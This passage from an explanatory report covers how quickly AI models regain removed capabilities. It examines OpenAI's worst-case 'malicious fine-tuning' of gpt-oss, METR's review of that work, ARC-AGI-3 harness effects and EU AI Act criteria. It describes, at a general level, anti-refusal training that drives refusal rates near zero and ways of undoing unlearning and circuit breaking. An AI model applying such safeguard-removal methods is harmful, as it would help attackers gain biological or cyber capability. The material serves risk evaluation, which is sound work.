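How quickly a model relearns also depends on choices the tester makes, such as the *learning rate*, or how much each training step changes the weights. A poorly chosen rate can make a model seem well protected. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates in their main experiments and reported the best result. Rathi and Radford chose the rate that restored each model in the fewest steps. Both are sensible ways to estimate what a competent attacker could do, because an attacker can also try several rates and keep the best. O'Brien and colleagues report a single rate for their fine-tuning attacks, so their filtered models might relearn faster with another.

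The number of steps is a poor unit for comparing experiments because a step can include any amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens per step, while Shilov and colleagues used about 260,000 tokens of biology text and the same amount on other subjects. The attack on the Deep Ignorance models was nearly 29 times as long in steps as the one that restored Shilov's strictly filtered model, but only 3.3 times as long in tokens of biology text, and the Deep Ignorance models were 27 times larger.

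O'Brien and colleagues also argue that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to continue for several thousand more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Producing the WMDP questions and their accompanying text cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that a suitable fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Truly hazardous material could cost more, because fewer people have the expertise to write it. They add that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset affects how well it works.

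That expense protects filtered models much more than unlearned ones. Related facts can be enough to restore the rest of what an unlearned model lost, and encyclopedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking. But an attacker working with a filtered model has to find the material that was filtered out. If that material is already public, as GovAI points out it can be for genome models, the attacker may need to pay for little more than the training.

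## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, on August 5, 2025. Before the release, the company trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process it calls *malicious fine-tuning*. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model past a level that the company treats as dangerous, and it used the answer to help decide whether to release the models. By contrast, the experiments on withheld knowledge mostly measured how much training a model needed to catch up with an ordinary one.

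Five OpenAI researchers describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They observe that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates apply only to the released version of a model, and anyone with the weights can change it.

In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI calls a dangerous level of capability High. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get without it. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was not close to High in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change this.

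### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect relevant data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed the attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models to estimate what such an attacker could achieve.

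OpenAI's researchers chose reinforcement learning because it can add capabilities while preserving the way the model reasons. Since gpt-oss had already had a great deal of this training, they expected it to improve in particular areas but not to change dramatically overall. They published only a general description of the training to avoid helping attackers, and they kept the fine-tuned weights private.

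The imagined attacker probably lacks data and expertise more than computing power. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. That figure excludes the experiments a developer needs before a successful run.

The seven-figure budget describes the attacker. OpenAI doesn't report what its own fine-tuning cost, and the model card leaves cost estimates for later.

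### Removing refusals and adding capability

What OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning combines two kinds of training. *Anti-refusal training* rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. *Capability training* is meant to make it better at tasks in a chosen field. Training a model on ordinary science or security work could also improve its dangerous skills, even if the person training it doesn't intend that.

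Anti-refusal training cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%. With mild tuning, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This is a simple example of elicitation, since the model could already write answers to the unsafe requests.

Other researchers use the term "malicious fine-tuning" more narrowly. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes an attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests and keep its general ability, but doesn't try to teach it anything new. A defence that works against this attacker may do nothing to stop someone from adding a skill.

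A toolkit from the research group FAR.AI also concentrates on refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the *safety gap* as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI measures this using

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × share of requests the model complies with.

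Suppose a model would answer 60% of a set of hazardous questions correctly if it never refused, but it complies with only 5% of them. Its effective capability is the product of the two rates, 3%. Removing its refusals raises this to 60% without adding any knowledge. Among Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, effective capability grew with size because the larger models had more knowledge.

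Separating the effects of anti-refusal training and capability training takes three scores. Suppose a released model scores 0% because it refuses, 25% after anti-refusal training, and 32% after capability training as well. Capability training then accounts for 7 points, but someone who saw only the first and last scores might credit it with all 32. OpenAI avoided this problem by also testing a version of gpt-oss that had received only anti-refusal training.

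### How the fine-tuned model did in biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while working on a mix of existing, in-house and newly generated problems. They focused on browsing because it had substantially raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. They also added material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where early versions were furthest behind experts.

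The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts and with other models on OpenAI's four main tests. None of the rival open-weight models had received malicious fine-tuning.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
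| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% (most common expert answers) or 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the first, above the second | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below both | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Significantly above all three |

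The researchers also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 trained to comply with all requests, to approximate what attackers could get by tricking the public version. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on laboratory know-how and lower on the other three tests. This comparison used a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card's comparison, which used the release version, o3 scored higher on laboratory know-how too.

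SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests with OpenAI. They covered particular pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and probed it manually. OpenAI reports that the model fell short of o3 in overall reliability and depth in this part of the assessment.

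### Where the biology gains came from

On the long written questions, the researchers plotted the model's score against the number of training steps. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but its score rose past the expert score during training. The researchers say the horizontal axis is linear but don't state how many steps this took, so the cost of the improvement can't be worked out from the learning curve.

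The curve also combines the effects of the two kinds of training. The researchers attribute the biology gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater capability. When they later explain why cybersecurity training helped so little, they say that most of the biology improvement came from anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. A steep rise on this test is therefore weak evidence that the model learned much biology.

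The researchers tried using more computing power during the test by having several copies of the model answer each question on laboratory know-how independently, then taking the most common answer. Adding more copies brought no further improvement. Voting can correct occasional slips, but it doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. That was probably the case for the remaining errors, although the researchers tested voting on only one set of biology questions.

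OpenAI also checked whether having less biology in pre-training had held gpt-oss back. It had removed some hazardous documents from the training data and cut several other biology-related datasets roughly in half. Its o4-mini model had similar general ability but hadn't had its biology datasets halved. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology.

The researchers conclude that halving the data wasn't an easy way to make the model safer, and that an attacker might therefore gain little, at least quickly, from more pre-training on biology. The second conclusion is less secure. A fact that appears in many documents will usually survive when a developer discards half of them, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of documents that OpenAI removed completely. In their list of limitations, the researchers suggest that putting those documents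 back could improve the model beyond what reinforcement learning achieved, but they didn't try it.

### Why cybersecurity training added little

The cybersecurity tests were mostly *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 of these exercises, at high-school, university and unclassified levels, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also used five *cyber ranges*, small simulated networks in which an attacker must complete a series of steps.

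The fine-tuned model improved slightly on the professional exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the model card's results, it scored 3 percentage points below o3. Every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges when it worked alone. The researchers' paper reports some success when the models received hints, while the model card reports none.

In biology, the model improved mainly by browsing and by no longer refusing, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. It failed mostly because it lost time on slow commands, misused its tools, and gave up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security knowledge.

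If those weaknesses are what limited the score, an attacker who trained only on security exercises would be training the wrong skill. A general improvement in how well models carry out long tasks might raise the score much more. The 2025 result would then also be a poor guide to later models, even ones with no extra security training.

The researchers also trained gpt-oss to copy successful solutions from another OpenAI model, and they had it propose several next actions at each step and choose the best. No method raised the score by more than four percentage points.

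Simply trying again was more promising. The researchers estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts using

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α (alpha) reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. If p is 10% and the attempts are independent, α is 1 and twelve attempts give a 72% chance of success. If α is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, twelve attempts give only 31%.

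The researchers fitted this formula to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75% on the professional set. This is probably a long extrapolation, since OpenAI's standard test used 16 attempts. The researchers think so many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for weaknesses, but would deter an attacker who had to avoid notice on a live system.

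The cyber-range results are harder to interpret because a model that completes nine steps out of ten gets the same 0% as one that can't start. The scores before and after training therefore don't show whether training brought the model closer to success.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for both fields and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either, even after fine-tuning.

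### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method while the work was under way. METR (2025) says it made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. METR saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

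METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which it said was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already passed the expert score. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to add training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it, and reran all the models. It also added training data on protocol errors.

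METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the adopted recommendations in METR's own table add up to eight. The model card lists 22 recommendations from all reviewers combined, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the other only partly addressed. That one was to set clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI answered that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, but it didn't share them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Publicly, it describes the decision as holistic, based on test results, likely threats and safeguards.

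On the test of laboratory know-how, every model in the model card's comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved when OpenAI took their most common answers. Whether fine-tuned gpt-oss "reached expert level" therefore depends on which figure OpenAI uses as the threshold. A reader who doesn't know the threshold can't work out how far below it the model finished, or how much more training might have closed the gap.

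METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish its account. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also didn't ask it to consider an organisation with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that might heavily retrain the model for its own purposes and then publish the new weights.

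### Comparing gpt-oss with models that had no extra training

OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss could reach High, and also how much its release would add to what people could already download. It gave the second question more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do very little about an open-weight model after publishing it.

The researchers gave gpt-oss malicious fine-tuning and a browser, then compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which had mostly received neither. Fine-tuning the rivals in the same way would have made the comparison fair, but the researchers say they didn't have the capacity. They acknowledge that their comparison understates how dangerous the rivals could become.

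The comparison can still show that gpt-oss adds little. If a rival matches fine-tuned gpt-oss without extra training, it would presumably do at least as well after training. Rivals matched it on most of the biology tests. Where fine-tuned gpt-oss came out ahead, as on TroubleshootingBench, its lead can't be attributed to malicious fine-tuning or browsing alone, because the original gpt-oss also beat the other models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities without substantially advancing what open-weight models could do.

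In the version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the researchers say they believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Most of the evidence for this judgement about harm is scores on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

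### What one large budget can show

OpenAI measured how well gpt-oss performs after training it extensively with one main method. This is like testing only after 10,000 examples in the first section's invented table. It is a sensible way to decide whether to release a model if the model stays below the threshold, because attackers with less money would probably also fail to reach the threshold with the same method.

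The choice is less informative where the model passes an important level. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts on long written questions about biological threats, but the published curve doesn't show whether an attacker would need a thousand dollars or a million to match that result. The cost could be low, since much of the improvement came from removing refusals.

Even the results below the threshold don't show the most the model could do. The researchers list several ways they might have underestimated it. Their training dataset was fairly small, didn't cover every skill, and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only simple tools, and other researchers have had better results by dividing hacking tasks among several cooperating models.

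The people who might attack a model also have very different budgets. In a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, written by staff of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe four groups:

- ordinary users, who don't change the weights;
- skilled developers, who fine-tune on a single machine with published tools;
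- professional teams, who can fine-tune the whole model and build systems around it;
- well-resourced actors, with money, data and expertise comparable to a developer's.

OpenAI's attacker falls between the last two groups. The researchers note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. But Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can download a version that a professional team has already fine-tuned.

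### Tests of open-weight models released in 2026

Tse and colleagues say developers should treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. As of early October 2026, however, nobody appears to have given a 2026 open-weight model both kinds of training and published the scores.

The nearest equivalent comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities" among its tests, alongside internal evaluations and testing by four outside organisations. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

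Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same approach. Neither card gives scores for these variants or the amount of training they received, and neither mentions training to increase capability in biology or hacking. Judging by the cards, the company tested for hidden capability but may not have tested how much capability a determined attacker could add.

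Such an attack would also cost much more per training step on Inkling than on gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Inkling has 975 billion parameters and needs 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors to run at full precision. Outsiders can also fine-tune Inkling through Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's own service.

Z.AI took a different precaution with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.AI widened access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging access this way gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights.

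The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published a test of how 27 models respond to requests that could help terrorists. The testers asked each question once, with no follow-up, and describe all their figures as lower bounds. Two of the models had their safeguards removed, which the testers treated as a worst case. This worst case is much milder than the one OpenAI tried to create, because it only shows what a model will do when it no longer refuses.

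The stronger test is probably needed more now than in 2025. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them in certain categories. An attacker who starts with a stronger model may have less capability to add.

Thinking Machines Lab has since offered to fund research on the missing measurement. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company asks how to estimate the loss of safeguards "as a function of a motivated attacker's time, data, or optimization effort". An answer would be a learning curve with one of those quantities on the horizontal axis.

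## ARC-AGI-3 and learning an unfamiliar task during the test

A model can also learn during a test, without prior training on the task or any change to its weights. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to measure this. The model gets no instructions, and the testers measure how much experience of each game it needs by counting the actions it takes to work out the game and win.

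### Skill and how efficiently a system acquires it

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, set out the idea behind these tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can be highly skilled yet unable to handle anything new. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill across a range of tasks, taking into account how unfamiliar those tasks are to it. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Testers therefore need to control for knowledge and practice to distinguish a fast learner from a system that already knew the answer.

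*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

Learnability is narrower than Chollet's concept of intelligence because it concerns one model and one task, and it isn't adjusted for prior knowledge. Suppose a model learns to write attack code from ten examples because its training data included a lot of code. Chollet would credit it with less intelligence because of that prior knowledge, but an attacker would still need only ten examples to teach it.

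### How the games work and how ARC Prize scores them

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid and has several levels. The model must experiment to learn what its actions do, which part of the grid it controls and how to win. Later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its own tests, and 55 private games for its competition. The games are meant to require only basic concepts that people share, such as what an object is.

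To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were all playing each game for the first time. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An action is any move that affects the game. ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning or the use of tools, so a model can think for as long as it likes before moving without lowering its score. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took, then

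level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model scores 100% if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number.

Take a game with five levels and a baseline of 10 actions on each. A model completes the first two levels in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, but never completes the fifth:

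game score = (1×1 + 2×1 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 4.75 / 15, or about 32%.

If it had matched the human baseline on all four levels, it would have scored 10/15, or 66.7%, which is the most a model can score without finishing the last level.

A typical person would not necessarily score 100%, even though ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players for one of those games, and only five of them completed all nine levels.

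*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the action count includes both exploration, which is finding out how the game works, and execution, which is carrying out a plan. The count is therefore not purely a measure of learning. If the shortest solution to a level takes 8 moves, people typically take 10, and a model takes 12, the model has made twice as many unnecessary moves as people but still scores 69%. The cap also hides differences among the fastest learners. With a baseline of 100 actions, a model that takes 93 and one that takes 50 both score 1.15.

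### From 0.50% to 100% in eight months

After the release, ARC Prize made the scoring more lenient. It changed the baseline on each level from the second-best human to the median human and raised the cap from 1 to 1.15. Under the revised rules, the best model at the March release scored 0.50%.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier work. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported results from its Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features each provider designed for its own models.

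| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

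ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July record, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September figures. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the foundation's annual competition. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The harness was presumably the Provider Adapter, since Faisal gives a much lower score for the model with the standard harness.

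Which of the two newest models learns unfamiliar games better depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and 2 points lower with the other.

### What a model can remember between moves

OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did very badly at these simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the model's memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not its earlier reasoning. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

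OpenAI changed both of these things by keeping the private reasoning from one move to the next and replacing the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises the older part of a long record. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests.

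In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra and found a larger effect on games the public can't see. ARC Prize also varied *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
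| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% thus come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as wide. With its memory intact, Astra scored nearly the same however much it reasoned. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to none in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

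Astra's weights stayed the same in all these runs, so anything it learned during a game was stored only in the record of its earlier work. A harness that discards part of that record also discards some of the learning. The measured speed of learning therefore depends on both the model and its memory, and a claim about it needs to specify the harness, just as a claim about fine-tuning needs to specify the training method.

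OpenAI and ARC Prize draw different lessons from this. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the settings in its own products, because they match how people use the models. This favours OpenAI, but the argument is sound for tests of dangerous capabilities. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already use both settings, so someone misusing a model would have them too. A tester who relied on the official harness in July would have measured GPT-5.6 Sol at about a third of the score it could reach.

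ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, which it regards as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, in which the model must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features built for it. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

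After OpenAI published its July results, Chollet accepted the use of general settings that are open to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. The designers of such a harness can do much of the learning for the model. This evidently happened in an early test reported by The Decoder, where a model with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

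### Tools and the cost of an action

Tools can help as much as memory. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. According to the vendor of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% when it could search a log of the game and run its own scripts. Its official score was 30.16%.

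None of this code counts as an action, so a model can build a simulation of the game, try thousands of moves inside it, and then play only the winning ones. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats the PRO-LONG results as the performance of the model and its tools combined.

A model can also score low for reasons other than slow learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend mainly on how well a model perceives the grid, not on how well it plans. If so, a model that can't make out the objects in a grid of numbers might learn quickly when the game is displayed differently.

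Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they eventually won.

People learned the games for far less money, though. That Astra run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra therefore needed half the experience but around 20 times the money, so whether it or people appear to learn more efficiently depends on which of the two a tester reports.

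### Training on the test task's own examples

Developers can also let a model's weights change during a test. In *test-time training*, the system receives a new task, makes a small training set from the task's examples, trains on it, and then answers.

Test-time training became well known through ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, which has no games. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to another grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) made extra training examples by holding back one pair at a time as a practice question and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task. With this method, a model with eight billion parameters solved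 53% of the public validation tasks. Combining the model with a system that writes programs raised the score to 61.9%, which they reported as matching the average human score.

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid puzzle but is harder, and the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored only 24% on its private tasks. ARC Prize (2025) described the year's main theme as *refinement loops*, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. Test-time training fits that description because it repeatedly improves the model's weights. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, the best entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and another team won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. He attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt to each task during the test.

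The competition entries had to run offline on a single processor within nine hours, and the winning ones are open source. So good performance on unfamiliar games isn't limited to companies that can spend $17,000 on a run. However, the competition uses different games from the company tests, and the scores aren't directly comparable.

Only people who can change a model's weights can use test-time training. Anyone who can send a model a message can use in-context learning, and can save the model's notes and give them to a fresh copy.

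### Whether fast learning of puzzles predicts fast learning of hazardous tasks

If models that learn new games quickly also learn hazardous tasks quickly, testers could use harmless games as a warning sign. There is some evidence of a link in the methods GPT-6 Astra used in ARC-AGI-3's games. Exploring an unknown system, writing down its rules and building tools for it would also help someone break into an unfamiliar network. OpenAI also reports on Astra's launch page that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These scores don't show that one ability predicts the other, because a new flagship model is usually better than its predecessors at most things.

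Other evidence suggests that scores are only weakly related even between puzzle benchmarks. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but score 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The page doesn't say which harness produced each figure, so differences in harness may account for part of the gap.

Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it only tied with two other models and improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a Witness game used common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training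 on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public.

A model that has practised on hundreds of similar games may look like a fast learner in general when it is fast only at that kind of game, a difficulty Chollet raised in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) similarly argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training data covers a subject. If that is right, a model's speed on a hazardous task will depend more on what it already knows about the subject than on its speed at games.

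Skill at these puzzles also requires very little knowledge. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It has no knowledge of biology or computer security and can't read a question about either. Conversely, GPT-5.6 Sol could do research mathematics but scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the games, even with its memory intact. A poor score on unfamiliar puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model lacks ability in a specialist subject.

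ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out specialist knowledge, which many hazardous tasks require. A user can sometimes supply this knowledge in the prompt, but has to know which documents to provide. For example, models trained without hazardous biology answered questions correctly when the prompt included an abstract. The games also respond instantly and in the same way every time, and a wrong move has almost no consequences. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

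By these standards, hacking is the hazardous field most like the games. A model can try a command, see the result within seconds and try another, and much of what it needs to know is already in its training data. Laboratory work is much less like the games, because an experiment may take days and fail for reasons nobody can see, and a person has to carry it out by hand. That person still has to learn the physical skills, however quickly the model learns.

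## What laws and company safety policies ask about learning

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention how well an AI model can learn. Annex XIII lists criteria that the European Commission can use to decide whether a model falls under the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models. The list includes a model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". This adaptability is close to learnability, but there appears to be no official method for measuring it.

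A rule about dangerous capabilities can require a developer to report the finished model's score, its score after further training, or how much further training it would need to reach a given score. Most rules require only the first. A few require the second but don't specify how much training. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company has since replaced, probably came closest to requiring the third.

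### Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to Recital 111, the total includes any fine-tuning before deployment. It therefore doesn't count training that someone else might do later.

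The Commission can also put a model in the category by decision under Article 52, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In doing so, it applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which cover the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users.

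Besides adaptability, the criterion on capability tests includes the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, its autonomy, and the tools it can use, so it covers both what a model can do now and what it could learn. The Commission has to make an overall assessment, and the Act gives no weights for the criteria.

Adaptability matters most for models below the compute threshold, because models above it are normally in the category already. Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

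For a model below the threshold, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the category. A small model that performs poorly today might not qualify, even if someone could cheaply train it to do one dangerous task. The words "new, distinct tasks" also suggest general adaptability, which is closer to what ARC-AGI-3 measures than to the cost of training a model to do a specific hazardous task.

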